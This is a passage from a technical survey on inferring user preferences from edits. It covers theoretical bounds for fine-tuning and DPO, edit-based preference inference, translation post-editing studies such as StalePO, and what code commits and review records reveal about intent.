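With γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.9 after one round and 0.48 after seven, and it falls below 0.1 only after 22. With γ = 0.01, it takes 230 rounds to fall below 0.1. Repeated editing therefore converges on the preferred distribution, but most of the distance may remain after one round.

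These are upper limits, and some editors are much faster. Misra and colleagues show that their assumptions can hold together with an example in which the editor ignores the draft and picks from a fixed list. With ten letters and γ set to 0.1, this editor picks the best letter 19% of the time and each of the others 9%. One round reaches π* exactly, but the result is usually not the best letter, because that letter has only a 19% chance under π*.

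Nobody edits the same letter 22 times, so the nearest practical equivalent is to train a model on edits, let users correct its new drafts, and train again. Misra and colleagues also analyse this procedure. In their scheme, each batch of edits must be about 1/(1 − γ)² times as large as the last, or 23% larger when γ is 0.1.

### How much data each method needs

The bounds below limit a trained model's shortfall, up to constant factors. The shortfall is the model's expected editing cost plus its penalty for moving away from π_ref, minus the same total for π*. |Π| is the number of candidate models, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and D is the average total variation distance between π_ref and π*.

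For supervised fine-tuning, about log(|Π|/δ)/ε² records bring the shortfall down to

ε + (1 − γ)D

More records reduce ε but not the second term, because a perfect imitator of one round of edits stops where one round of editing stops. (A variant of the bound, for a γ that differs between requests, uses √D.)

DPO has no such remainder. Its shortfall is at most ε after about C log(|Π|/δ) / (β²s²ε²) records. C measures coverage, or how well the pairs in the file test the differences between candidate models, and s is the slope of σ at the largest reward difference those models allow. If that difference is 5, s is 0.0066, and DPO needs about 1,400 times as many records as it would where the slope is steepest.

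The editor's habits still matter, even though γ does not appear in this bound. The proof treats the pairs that edits produce as if their second text came from π* regardless of the draft. Under the balance equation, this is true only if the editor's version does not depend on the draft. Tenants who change only single words produce no pairs that compare two orders of paragraphs, even after a million edits. For such editors, C would have to be calculated from the pairs they actually produce, and it could be infinite.

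The cost method needs about [log(|Π|/δ) + K d log(|F|/δ)] / ε² records, where |F| is the number of candidate cost functions and d measures how complicated they are. K is the average of (π*/π_ref)² over the original model's drafts. K is 10 if π* spreads its probability evenly over a tenth of those drafts, and 1,000 if it does so over a thousandth. This bound requires neither assumption about the editor, because the theory already measures success by the amount of editing. It does require f to be pessimistic, assigning each draft the highest cost consistent with the data. Misra and colleagues call this computationally impractical in general and did not run the method.

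### The experiments

They tested the other two methods, and two combinations of them, on summaries and emails based on four kinds of document, including old books and US bills. Each kind came with a hidden description of the style the user wanted, such as "bullet points, parallel structure, brief". An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote the drafts, and a 32-billion-parameter model that could see the description edited them. The researchers collected 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from a "strong" user, which applied the whole description, and the same number of each from a "weak" user, which applied a random part of it each time. The strong user then edited 200 new drafts from each trained model.

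The scores are edit distances divided by the length of the draft, so lower is better and a complete rewrite can exceed 1.

| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
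| Both objectives added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

The theory predicts that imitation does worse when each edit only partly corrects the output. This happened on summaries, where supervised fine-tuning on the weak user's edits was hardly better than no training. On emails the difference was small. DPO beat imitation in three of the four settings, but with the strong user's summaries it did worse than no training. Some DPO-trained models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut the repeated text before scoring.

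Adding the two objectives worked very well on summaries. The last method in the table trains all three models and chooses between them during the 200 test rounds, favouring the one that has needed the least editing so far but occasionally trying the others. Misra and colleagues measured how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting. The gap was nearly the same for the two combinations, at 0.16, compared with 0.58 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.87 for DPO.

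When a different language model did the editing at test time, the ranking of the methods stayed much the same, but the amount of editing changed. The untrained model's score fell from 0.95 to 0.85 on summaries and from 0.51 to 0.42 on emails, although neither the model nor the hidden styles had changed. Edit distance therefore partly measures the editor, which is a problem for any method that treats it as a measure of the draft's quality. The new editor had the same preferences as the old one, so the test covers a change in editing habits but not in preferences.

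The weak user leaves out different preferences each time, unlike a hurried person such as the tenant, who always leaves out the same one. Over thousands of records, every preference therefore appears in some of the weak user's edits.

### Putting the preference into words

Another approach is to leave the model's weights unchanged and write a description of what the user seems to like. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) calls this framework PRELUDE and its method CIPHER. The paper points out that training a separate model for every user is expensive, and that users can read and correct a written description.

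CIPHER keeps a list of past requests, each with a description of the preference behind it. For a new request, it finds the most similar past ones, usually five, and a language model merges their descriptions into one, which goes into the prompt for the draft. If the user then changes the draft by more than a set amount, the language model receives both versions and writes a short phrase explaining the edits. If the user changes little or nothing, CIPHER stores the description it just used, on the assumption that it worked.

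GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user. Over 200 summaries, the user changed about 48,300 tokens without any learning, 33,000 with the best version of CIPHER, and 6,600 with an "oracle" that received the true preference. For emails, the totals were 31,100, 8,400 and 1,900. Inferring a single preference for all kinds of document, regardless of context, led to more editing of summaries than no learning did.

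Less editing did not reliably mean a more accurate description of the user's preference. Gao and colleagues checked whether each inferred preference was closer to the true one than to those for other kinds of document. Among the four versions of CIPHER, the one that scored highest on this test also needed the most editing, in both tasks. The results varied a lot between runs, so the order may be due to chance, but they don't support using edit distance to judge whether a system has understood someone.

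Gao and colleagues found that the most common failure on summaries was in describing the user's preferences from a single draft and its edit. The descriptions often left out preferences, such as wanting short sentences or a story told in the second person.

This step is hard because one edit fits many descriptions. The tenant who replaced "disappointed" with "concerned" may dislike emotional language, want to stay on good terms with this landlord, or just think that "disappointed" sounds like a schoolteacher. Each explanation makes the edit likely, so the likelihood ratios between them are close to 1, but they make different predictions for a letter to a friend or to a negligent airline. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the same difficulty for choices in general. Options usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference decided the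 choice. In the paper's experiments, predictions improved when people could edit a verbal account of their own preferences. The survey *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) separates edit actions, such as deletions, from the intentions behind them, and a record of y and ȳ contains only the actions.

More examples from the same person can rule out some descriptions. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) splits each inferred description into parts and discards any part that the user's other texts do not support. This step gained under 2%, while repeatedly writing a new draft from the description, comparing it with the user's text and revising the description gained about 15%. The full method beat CIPHER by 33 points on a scale from no knowledge of the preference to full knowledge, but about 21 of those points came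 from better prompts. The method also learned from texts that the simulated user had written without a draft to correct.

### What a simulated editor can test

Researchers can test a method on an artificial editor whose preference they know. They can then compare the inferred preference with the true one, and change how thoroughly the editor works while keeping its preference fixed, neither of which is possible with real people. If a method fails under these conditions, there is little reason to expect it to succeed with people.

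Success is harder to interpret because the hidden preference is a list of phrases, which suits a method that looks for phrases, and because in PRELUDE the same model wrote the edits and explained them. The simulated user also answers yes or no to whether a draft is good enough before editing it. Gao and colleagues added this step because GPT-4, when told to edit, changed even drafts that already satisfied the preference. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues object that the yes-or-no answer hides the difference between a draft that meets 65% of the preferences and one that meets them all.

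The artificial editor also has plenty of time and skill. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 turned a plain summary of a diamond robbery into a children's story that begins "Once upon a time in the big, bustling city of New York". Few people would do that much work on a draft, so these experiments provide little evidence about editors who have the time or skill to reach only a few versions of it.

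Studies of simulated customers give another reason for caution, although they concern conversations, not editing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people and found the models too cooperative, too uniform and too positive in their feedback. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that tests with simulated users underestimated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

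Gao and colleagues did run a small test with human editors. Three people went through 20 summaries, some by CIPHER and some by the oracle. Their instructions were to imagine that they preferred a given style and to change only what did not fit it. They edited 40% of CIPHER's summaries and 23% of the oracle's, even though GPT-4 had written the oracle's with the exact preference in its prompt. Because the preferences were assigned, the test could not show how people edit text they need for themselves.

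## Why does a corrected translation stay close to the machine's draft?

Professional translators correct text that somebody will use, and there are far more of them than the three people in Gao and colleagues' test. A company puts a manual or a web page through a machine translator, and a post-editor compares the draft with the original and corrects it before publication. The corrected version, or post-edit, usually keeps much of the draft's wording. The editor may have kept it because it was good, because they were told to, or because they thought of nothing else with the draft already on the screen. A learner that treats every surviving word as the editor's choice is right only when the editor kept the wording because it was good.

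### The editor's instructions

Under ISO 18587, the international standard for post-editing (ISO, 2017), editors should use as much of the machine's output as possible in both full and light post-editing, as Rico Pérez (2024) points out in *Re-thinking Machine Translation Post-Editing Guidelines*. Full post-editing should produce something comparable to a human translation, but even an editor aiming for that quality is expected to keep whatever is usable. Light post-editing should produce "a merely comprehensible text", with no attempt to match a human translator. TAUS, an industry association, uses a similar division, and O'Brien (2022) notes that its full level includes stylistic changes. According to Hu and Cadwell, TAUS relates the effort required to the quality of the raw draft and the quality expected at the end.

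Instructions for particular jobs can be blunter. Semantix, a translation company, tells editors in its guide *How to work with light post-editing* to keep as much of the raw output as they can and to ignore style and consistency of terminology. It pays by the word and expects editors to work about twice as fast as in ordinary translation. *Post-Editing Instructions* (2009), a brief for full post-editing, rules out purely stylistic changes and requires as few edits as possible. Under this brief, editors should leave the text alone if they can't immediately think of an improvement. The brief also discourages trying alternatives and then returning to the original, so even a complete log of this job would contain few abandoned attempts like the informative one in the boiler letter.

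The likelihood should account for the editor's brief, time and skill. Suppose a draft contains a clumsy but accurate phrase. In this invented example, an editor who likes the phrase keeps it 98% of the time, and one who dislikes it but has orders to ignore style keeps it 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.09, so the surviving phrase is almost no evidence of the editor's taste. If the second editor were free to rewrite and kept the phrase only 30% of the time, the ratio would be 3.3. A light post-edit may still be exactly the cheap, readable text the client ordered, but it reflects the client's budget, and a learner can infer little from it about good prose.

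Editors don't follow their briefs exactly, either. Rico Pérez reports that translators find it hard to separate essential changes from preferential ones, and tend to do a full post-edit even when the job calls for a light one. O'Brien asks what counts as an "essential" fix, since organisations differ. In September 2026, DIN (2026) published a draft revision that extends the standard to "non-human translation" and keeps light post-editing in an annex. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, explains that the customer's specifications will guide the level of editing, so the brief may vary even more from one job to the next.

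### Counting the changes

The usual measure of distance between two translations is the translation edit rate, or TER:

TER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / number of words in the reference

TER is based on the fewest edits needed to turn the machine's draft into a reference translation. Moving a word or a run of words counts as one edit. In ordinary TER, the reference is written independently of the draft. In HTER, the human-targeted form, the reference is the post-edited version of that same draft. *DivEMT* (2022) uses HTER to compare post-editing across six languages.

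In an example from *Post-Editing Instructions*, a machine translated "The exact protocol depends on your hardware" as "Le moment exact protocole dépend de votre matériel", with a stray word and two others in the wrong order. The smallest correction deletes "moment" and shifts "protocole" in front of "exact". That makes two edits for a seven-word result, so HTER is 2/7, or 0.29. The editor also replaced "exact" with its synonym "précis", a change the brief marks as unnecessary, which raises HTER to 3/7, or 0.43. A translator who had never seen the draft might have written "Votre matériel détermine le protocole exact à suivre" (an invented example). Turning the draft into that sentence takes two shifts and four substitutions over eight words, so TER is 6/8, or 0.75.

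All three French sentences are acceptable, so a higher rate does not mean a worse draft. A draft with a low rate can also contain a serious error. *Estimating post-editing effort* (Scarton, Forcada and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a machine translated advice not to buy a product as "Do buy this product". Adding "not" is one edit in a nine-word sentence, so the rate is 0.11.

### Does the draft shape the result?

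Dhaipule and colleagues studied 24,220 English–Hindi segments, which are short units of text, often sentences. Amazon's editors had corrected drafts from an older system, and the researchers measured how far each post-edit was from that draft and from a newer model's translation. The mean TER was 0.426 to the old draft and 0.517 to the newer translation. The post-edit was closer to the old draft in 55.3% of segments and closer to the newer translation in 23.7%, with the rest tied. The researchers conclude that the editors corrected the text without retranslating it.

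That is surely true, but it would also be true of a perfect editor, since anyone who repairs only the faults in a draft will end up close to it. The newer model may also choose different words from most Hindi translators, which would partly explain the larger distance. To find out how much the draft influenced the editors, we would need to know what they would have written without it, or with a different one.

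In Scarton and colleagues' data, five professionals each corrected the same 1,047 English–Spanish segments, which 41 different systems had drafted. The drafts were an average distance of 0.29 from the post-edits and 0.57 from independent human translations of the same segments. The five editors' averages ranged only from 0.25 to 0.32. Despite their own habits of phrasing, all five stopped at roughly half the distance of an independent translation, so they must have accepted a good deal of wording that another translator would not have chosen. The gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the drafts influenced any one editor, because the independent translators were different people, and the drafts came from systems of 2008 to 2012.

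Researchers also look for traits of machine translation that survive editing, and call the resulting language "post-editese". In *Post-editese*, Toral (2019) compared post-edits with translations from scratch in three datasets covering six combinations of dataset and language direction. One measure was lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. It was lower in the post-edits in all six cases, by between 1.2% and 4.8%, and the difference was statistically significant in five. The raw machine translations were lower still. In the five cases where the raw text came from the same systems as the edited drafts, editing closed between 30% and 81% of the gap to human translation. These fractions resemble the α of coactive learning but don't estimate it, because more variety doesn't always make a translation more useful. In a software manual, for example,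 a varied vocabulary would be a nuisance.

Toral compared edited translations that began as different machine drafts. For subtitles translated from English into German, drafts from neural systems had less varied vocabulary than drafts from older statistical systems (12.2% below human translation, compared with 9.6%). A smaller difference remained after editing (4.2% below, compared with 3.5%). The French subtitles followed the same pattern. The neural systems were better, in that their drafts needed fewer corrections overall, but the edited versions of those drafts were further from human translation in vocabulary variety.

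The evidence has gaps. Professionals post-edited the subtitles, but the people who translated them from scratch were not necessarily professionals. In another dataset, the from-scratch translators worked from a Czech original, not from the text that the machines translated. Not every trait survived post-editing, either. Post-edited sentences were closer to the length of the source in two datasets, but not consistently in the subtitles. Toral also cites a 2017 study by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a classifier with 55 features could pick out the post-edited news articles.

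In literary translation, *Emotion Profiling in LLM-Based Literary Translation* (2026) likewise finds that editing moves a draft's emotional vocabulary towards that of a human translation. The outcome again depended on which model had written the draft, with post-edits of GPT-3.5's drafts preserving the story's emotional peaks better than post-edits of GPT-4's. The study's explanation is that translators made larger revisions to the weaker drafts and only small refinements to the better ones. If so, editors may stay closer to a draft when it is good.

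People who revise a text tend to leave acceptable wording in place, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020), professionals corrected drafts without knowing which kind they had been given. They made few changes to either. In translations between German and Italian, they corrected slightly more of the human segments than of the machine ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

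The instructions editors receive also affect how much of a draft they change. In *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance*, Zouhar, Tamchyna and colleagues (2021) gave 15 professional post-editors an English text of 99 segments with Czech drafts from 13 systems. Some documents came with a human translation instead, and some with no draft. Seventeen other professionals then reviewed the results, with instructions to fix only true errors and not impose their own preferences. The researchers slipped one system's unedited draft into the review. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical to the draft, the reviewers' version scored 0.92 and the post-editors' version 0.80. The reviewers changed less even though they had noticed the draft's faults and given it the worst error score in the study. They did not change less of the human translation (0.87, against 0.90 for post-editors),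 so the instruction may not account for the whole gap. Reviewers also expect to find text that someone has already corrected.

### Unnecessary changes and missed faults

The words an editor changes are better evidence of intent than the words left alone, but some changes improve nothing. Replacing "exact" with "précis", for example, produces a preference pair in which neither text is better. Editors may also disagree about which changes are needed. Rico Pérez cites a 2017 pilot study by Koponen and Salmi in which five student translators, working from English into Finnish, interpreted the guidelines differently.

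Minder, Mestivier and Kübler (2026), in *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, classify edits as good corrections, superfluous changes or incorrect changes. They gave two groups the same instructions for editing French translations of scientific abstracts. One group was four translators and linguists, and the other was 16 language technology researchers, who were encouraged to edit translations of their own papers. The two groups' versions differed significantly, especially in terminological accuracy and fluency. On the 24 abstracts that both groups edited, the drafts averaged 175 words, the translators' versions 177 and the researchers' versions 196. A plausible reason is that authors add things they want to say, while translators try to stay faithful to the source text. If that is right, translators' edits are a poor guide to how much people would change in drafts of their own letters.

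Missed faults are easier to count, because a second person can look for them. Zouhar and colleagues' reviewers scored each error from 0 (neutral) to 3 (critical) and added up the scores for each sentence. Text that professionals had already corrected once still averaged 0.51 per sentence, equivalent to about one minor error in every two sentences.

The same scores, where lower is better, support the weaker assumption that a correction improves on its draft. The draft that scored 0.83 unedited scored 0.28 after post-editing, the best result in the study. Translations from scratch scored 0.61, so staying close to the draft evidently did not make these translations worse than fresh ones. In an experiment with Wikipedia articles, described in Toral's survey of earlier work, readers also ranked post-edits above translations from scratch in all three languages tested.

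Editors also seem to overlook some kinds of fault more than others. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) examined whether revisers correct wording that follows the source too literally. Human revisers changed 52.2% of the segments in human drafts and were more likely to change literal ones. The correlation was statistically significant, but at 0.03 it is almost useless for predicting what a reviser will change. Language models given the same task rewrote between 87% and 99% of the segments. GPT-4 also rewrote too much when Gao and colleagues used it as their simulated user.

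### Training on the correction as a preference

Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024) argue in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* that post-edits are still worth using. Companies usually publish the post-edit and discard the draft, or keep the post-edit as an example to imitate. They argue that this wastes the editor's judgement of what was wrong with the draft. That judgement may even be better than an annotator's choice between two finished translations. Such translations can differ in fluency, accuracy and tone all at once, and earlier research found these choices less reliable than ratings on a five-point scale. A post-editor instead starts with one text and writes the other specifically to improve on it.

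The researchers trained a multilingual language model on 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft's software. Editors had left 6.4% of the German drafts and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged. The researchers tried imitation, a preference method, and combinations of the two. The preference method, a variant of DPO, trains toward a fixed gap between the log-probabilities of the edited translation and the draft, measured relative to the original model, so training does not keep widening the gap indefinitely.

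Training by imitation and then on a combined objective worked best. On XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality metric, the original German drafts scored 94.5 out of 100 and the human post-edits 97.0. The model that had only imitated the post-edits also scored 97.0, and the best model scored 97.6. For Russian, the drafts scored 91.4, the post-edits 93.8, imitation 93.6 and the best model 94.8. The best model in each language therefore scored higher than the corrections it had learned from, as coactive theory allows, although the margins are small and no human judges checked them. The preference method alone scored only 72.9 in Russian. The model could barely translate into Russian before training, and a comparison between two texts does not teach a model to produce either.

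Berger and colleagues also looked at how imitation affected the probability of the faulty drafts. Training the model to write the German post-edits made the drafts more probable too, although the model was never trained on them, because the two texts share most of their words. In Russian, the drafts' probability rose more than that of the post-edits. Before training, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability than the draft in 59% of edited Russian test pairs, compared with 57% after imitation and 68% after imitation plus the combined objective. A model trained only on the end state can therefore become more likely to repeat the mistake that the editor removed.

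### When the learner is already better than the correction

In Berger and colleagues' experiment, the post-edits were better than what the model could write before training. By contrast, Dhaipule and colleagues' newer model, with 120 billion parameters, already translated better overall than the old system and its editors together, though the editors still did better on a few points, mainly style and fluency. The researchers call such data "stale preferences". The weak form of the assumption still holds, since ȳ is better than the old draft y, but that doesn't imply that ȳ is better than b, the newer model's own translation.

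DPO rewards a wider gap between ȳ and y, and one way to widen it is to make ȳ more probable, which would be a step backwards here. StalePO, the researchers' alternative, is designed to teach the model the difference between y and ȳ without pulling it towards either. It minimises

σ(r(ȳ)) − σ(r(ȳ) − r(y)) + λ max(0, log [π_ref(b | x) / π(b | x)])

where

r(y) = β { log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + κ D(y) }

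and r(ȳ) has the same form. The reference model π_ref is now the newer model before this training, not the system that wrote the drafts.

The second term, −σ(r(ȳ) − r(y)), acts as DPO does, falling as the post-edit's reward rises relative to the draft's. The first term, σ(r(ȳ)), falls as the post-edit becomes less probable. Suppose r(ȳ) is 1 and r(y) is −1. The gap is 2, and the first two terms come to 0.73 − 0.88, or −0.15. If r(ȳ) is −1 and r(y) is −3, the gap is the same but the terms come to 0.27 − 0.88, or −0.61. DPO would score the two cases equally, but the StalePO objective is lower, and therefore better, in the second, where both texts have become less probable and the draft has fallen further. The objective tends to push the post-edit down but does not always do so. At the start, when both rewards are zero, it pushes down only the draft. It pushes down the post-edit only after a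 gap has opened, and only while r(ȳ) is closer to zero than the gap is.

Lowering the probability of both texts raises the probability of other outputs. The third term, the anchor, penalizes the model for making its own good translations less probable. The penalty is λ × 0.69 if b becomes half as probable as before, and zero if b becomes more probable.

D(y) compares the model's predictions over all possible next tokens with its original predictions at every position in the text, then adds up the differences. None of these differences is negative, so they cannot cancel, whereas a large rise at one word and a large fall at another can cancel in the log-probability of the whole text. Training is meant to lower both rewards, so adding D to them discourages changes spread across the sentence. The coefficient κ sets the weight of D.

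The researchers tested the model on 5,000 English–Hindi segments. Another language model judged each translation on seven criteria, including accuracy, terminology and agreement with Amazon's style guide. The table shows how pass rates changed from the untrained model, in percentage points. Amazon does not disclose the actual rates.

| Training method | Style | Fluency | Accuracy | All seven checks |
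|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of post-edits | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 | +1.8 |
| DPO | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Downward push only | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| Downward push and anchor | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 | +7.4 |
| StalePO | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 | +14.9 |
| StalePO, judged by translators | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 | +13.8 |

Professional translators judged 2,000 segments and confirmed the overall gain, but they saw a much larger improvement in fluency than the AI judge did. They did not judge the other methods, so the comparison with imitation and DPO depends on the AI judge. Dhaipule and colleagues describe all three mechanisms as necessary, but the downward push and the anchor produced half of the gain without the third mechanism.

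The loss of accuracy came from oversimplified translations. According to the translators' more detailed marks, most of it was minor cases of untranslated text, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. The model had learned from the editors to favor everyday words, often English ones in Hindi script, and sometimes went too far.

These results show that a post-edit can fix a fault correctly and still be a poor translation overall. The editors' corrections contained enough information to raise the pass rate by almost 15 points, but a model that copied the corrected texts gained less than 2. The model also copied the surrounding words, which came largely from an older and weaker translator.

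The same surrounding words can mislead anyone who uses post-edits to measure quality. When Dhaipule and colleagues scored models by how closely their output matched post-edits, imitation came first on three of four standard metrics. On BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, it gained 8.4 points over the untrained model. StalePO came last on three of the four metrics and second worst on the other, TER. In one case it lost points for translating "enter" with the everyday transliteration that Amazon's style guide requires, because the post-edit used a formal Hindi word. If the guide already applied when the editor worked on that segment, the end state went against an explicit instruction, and a learner would have been wrong to treat the formal word as intended.

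Using StalePO still requires knowing roughly what the corrections are good for. It biases both texts downwards, so the researchers advise against it where post-edits are better than the model's output in every respect. It also can't learn anything useful from post-edits that are no better in any respect. For Hindi, the researchers first used a language model to select post-edits that modernised the style or tidied the punctuation. For Turkish, they kept every post-edit, and the gain was 4.6 points. The Turkish model had less room to improve, so the lack of selection may explain only part of the difference between the two languages' gains.

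## What do edited, reviewed and merged code changes show?

A translation job usually leaves two texts, the machine's draft and the editor's correction. Programmers keep far more, because their tools store successive versions of a program and much of the discussion about each change. This makes code a good place to study what a finished version leaves out. One complication is that, unlike in the boiler letter example, someone else usually has to approve the correction.

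### From suggestion to merge

Suppose a programmer is writing a function that downloads a file. A coding assistant suggests a few lines in grey, and she presses tab to accept them. She rewrites some of the lines, then uses a version control system such as Git to make a commit, which is a snapshot of the code with a short message. When the work is ready, she opens a pull request, which asks the project to adopt her commits. A reviewer comments, she adds commits in reply, and somebody merges the result into the project's main version. If she hands the whole task to an AI agent, the agent may write the commits and open the pull request itself.

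| Stage | Usual record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The text and the time, in the assistant's logs | What she was about to type |
| Acceptance | A keypress | Whether she wants the lines as they are or as raw material |
| Local edits | Little or nothing outside the editor | Attempts, reversals and pauses |
| Commit | A snapshot and a message | Anything she wrote and removed since the last snapshot |
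| Review | Comments, approvals and further commits | Conversations elsewhere, and people who read the code without commenting |
| Merge | The diff, meaning the difference between the old main version and the new one | Often, the separate commits behind it |

Squashing combines several commits into one, so the separate commits disappear from the main history. In *Software History under the Lens* (Codoban, Srinivasa Ragavan and colleagues, 2015), developers reported that they squash their commits for code review and undo uncommitted work when an experiment reaches a dead end. Git also lets people amend old commits or reorganise a whole series of them. In *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues compared archived copies of 111 million public repositories and found rewritten histories in about 1.1% of them. Pull-request branches accounted for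 37.57% of the alterations. The study could not count commits that were created and removed between two archived copies, so the true amount of rewriting is higher.

### Accepting a suggestion and keeping it

GitHub tested whether suggestions from its coding assistant, Copilot, were more useful if they stayed in the code. For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) emailed 17,420 users of a free preview and matched 2,047 survey responses to usage logs. Users rated their agreement with 12 statements, for example that Copilot helped them finish tasks faster, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a score for perceived productivity. The logs recorded whether each accepted suggestion was unchanged, or "mostly unchanged" (an edit distance of less than 33%), after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds.

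Users accepted about 27% of the suggestions they saw. For the average user, 64% of accepted suggestions were unchanged after 30 seconds. After ten minutes, 46% were unchanged and 76% were at least mostly unchanged.

The acceptance rate had a correlation of 0.24 with perceived productivity, higher than any measure of persistence. The closest, at 0.23, was the share of all displayed suggestions that a user accepted and left mostly unchanged for 30 seconds, but that share depends heavily on the acceptance rate. Among accepted suggestions, the share still unchanged after ten minutes had a correlation of zero. Even 0.24 corresponds to only about 6% of the variation between users.

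Ziegler and colleagues propose that a suggestion can be "a useful template to tinker with". Such a template may help a programmer at least as much as a perfect but obvious line that saves a few keystrokes. This explanation fits the near-zero result well, but the study measured only correlations and so does not confirm it. If it is right, a suggestion that a programmer almost entirely rewrote may have helped her more than one she kept.

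However, the survey measured perceived productivity rather than intent. Respondents described how they found working with Copilot in general and were not asked what they wanted from any particular suggestion. A programmer may feel productive while the suggestions lead her to a design she would not have chosen. The results are a reason not to use survival to measure how much a draft helped, but they don't show how closely the final code matched what the programmer wanted.

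Companies still use the acceptance rate in 2026. GitHub shows it to customers on a dashboard and says in its guidance that a rising rate suggests increasing trust and usefulness. For its own models, GitHub also measures persistence by counting "accepted and retained characters" (*The road to better completions*). JetBrains, which makes programming tools, relies mainly on the ratio of completed code, the share of a user's code that came from accepted suggestions. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that JetBrains also tracks the acceptance rate, which is about 30%, and a cancel rate, which counts explicit dismissals such as pressing the escape key.

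The JetBrains researchers tested a filter that hides suggestions the user is likely to reject. In each of three programming languages, they compared users who had the filter with users who did not. With the filter, the acceptance rate was 33% to 48% higher. The ratio of completed code was 10% to 14% lower, but this decrease was not statistically significant. The acceptance rate can therefore rise without the assistant writing better code. Ziegler and colleagues had already pointed out that cutting every suggestion in half and showing the parts one after the other would probably raise the rate with little or no benefit to the user.

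### What never reaches a commit

Researchers who study software usually use commits because they are easy to obtain. Negara, Vakilian and colleagues (2012), in *Is It Dangerous to Use Version Control Histories to Study Source Code Evolution?*, measured what commits leave out. They built CodingTracker, an add-on that records every edit made in the Eclipse code editor. With it they collected 1,652 hours of work from 24 developers, of whom 13 were students and the others worked on open-source projects.

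In the paper's example, a developer starts with a function called "adjust" that multiplies a number by 5. She renames it "scale", renames a variable, switches from whole numbers to decimals, and changes the 5 to 4.9. Then she decides 4.9 is still not precise enough, changes it to 4.89 and commits. The commit doesn't include 4.9. Negara and colleagues call such a change "shadowed", because a later change to the same code element has replaced it.

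Among the 15 developers whose commits the tool could record, an average of 37% of changes were shadowed and never reached version control. Of the shadowed changes, 22% undid earlier edits or switched code off and on by turning it into comments. Negara and colleagues class the other 78% as authentic changes. But the undone edits may be more useful for inferring intent, because they resemble the opening paragraph that the tenant rewrote and then restored. A count of lost changes doesn't show how many of them would alter a conclusion about what the developer wanted. For example, moving from 4.9 to 4.89 shows that she cared about precision, but the final 4.89 suggests that too.

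The commits also mixed different kinds of work. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, as when the developer renamed the function. Among the ten developers with suitable data, 46% of the program elements they refactored also had other changes before the same commit, as did 58% of the whole functions they refactored. The tool counted only refactorings done with the editor's automatic commands and missed those done by hand. In the example, the versions before and after have so little in common that even a person would struggle to recognise the renaming.

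Mixed purposes in a commit matter because a learner may take the commit message as the reason for every changed line. *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* found that up to 15% of the bug fixes in the projects it examined also contained unrelated changes. Herbold had four people label each changed line in a set of bug-fixing commits, and estimated that 17% to 32% of the changes fixed the underlying problem. In the program's own files, the share was 66% to 87%, so many of the changes that didn't fix the problem must be in other files, such as tests.

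Agents seem to combine tasks more often than people do. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* that 39.9% of merged pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of pull requests that people wrote without such a tool. A common combination was a new feature with its tests, which a developer might well have wanted. But a reviewer who mainly wanted the feature may have accepted the tests because they came with it.

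### One change, two people's wishes

In code review, the author and the reviewer may want different things. Let c be the change the author submitted, c′ the version the reviewer asks for, and n the outcome where nothing is merged. If the reviewer will not approve c, the author can choose only between c′ and n. Choosing c′ shows that U(c′) ≥ U(n), where U is the author's utility, but it doesn't show whether the author prefers c′ to c, since c was not available. So even the weak form of the assumption, that a correction improves on the draft, may hold only for the reviewer.

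Reviewers also compromise. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) found that developers in the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt merged code without resolving 29.9% of the security defects that reviewers had spotted, and often nobody recorded a reason. A reviewer may have approved a fault because they considered it minor, lost an argument about it, or agreed that it could be fixed later.

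A revision that follows a comment may not be a response to it. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,166 comments by human reviewers on pull requests that were later merged. One language model classified whether each comment made a specific request, and another compared the request with the later changes. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, this procedure correctly identified whether the comment had been addressed about 91% of the time. The file commented on changed before the merge after 92% of the human comments, but pull request authors addressed only 60% of the comments, 56% fully and 4% in part. About a fifth of the comments, such as "Amazing!", made no specific request, and authors addressed about 75% of those that did. They addressed between 0.9% and 19.2% of comments by AI tools, depending on the tool.

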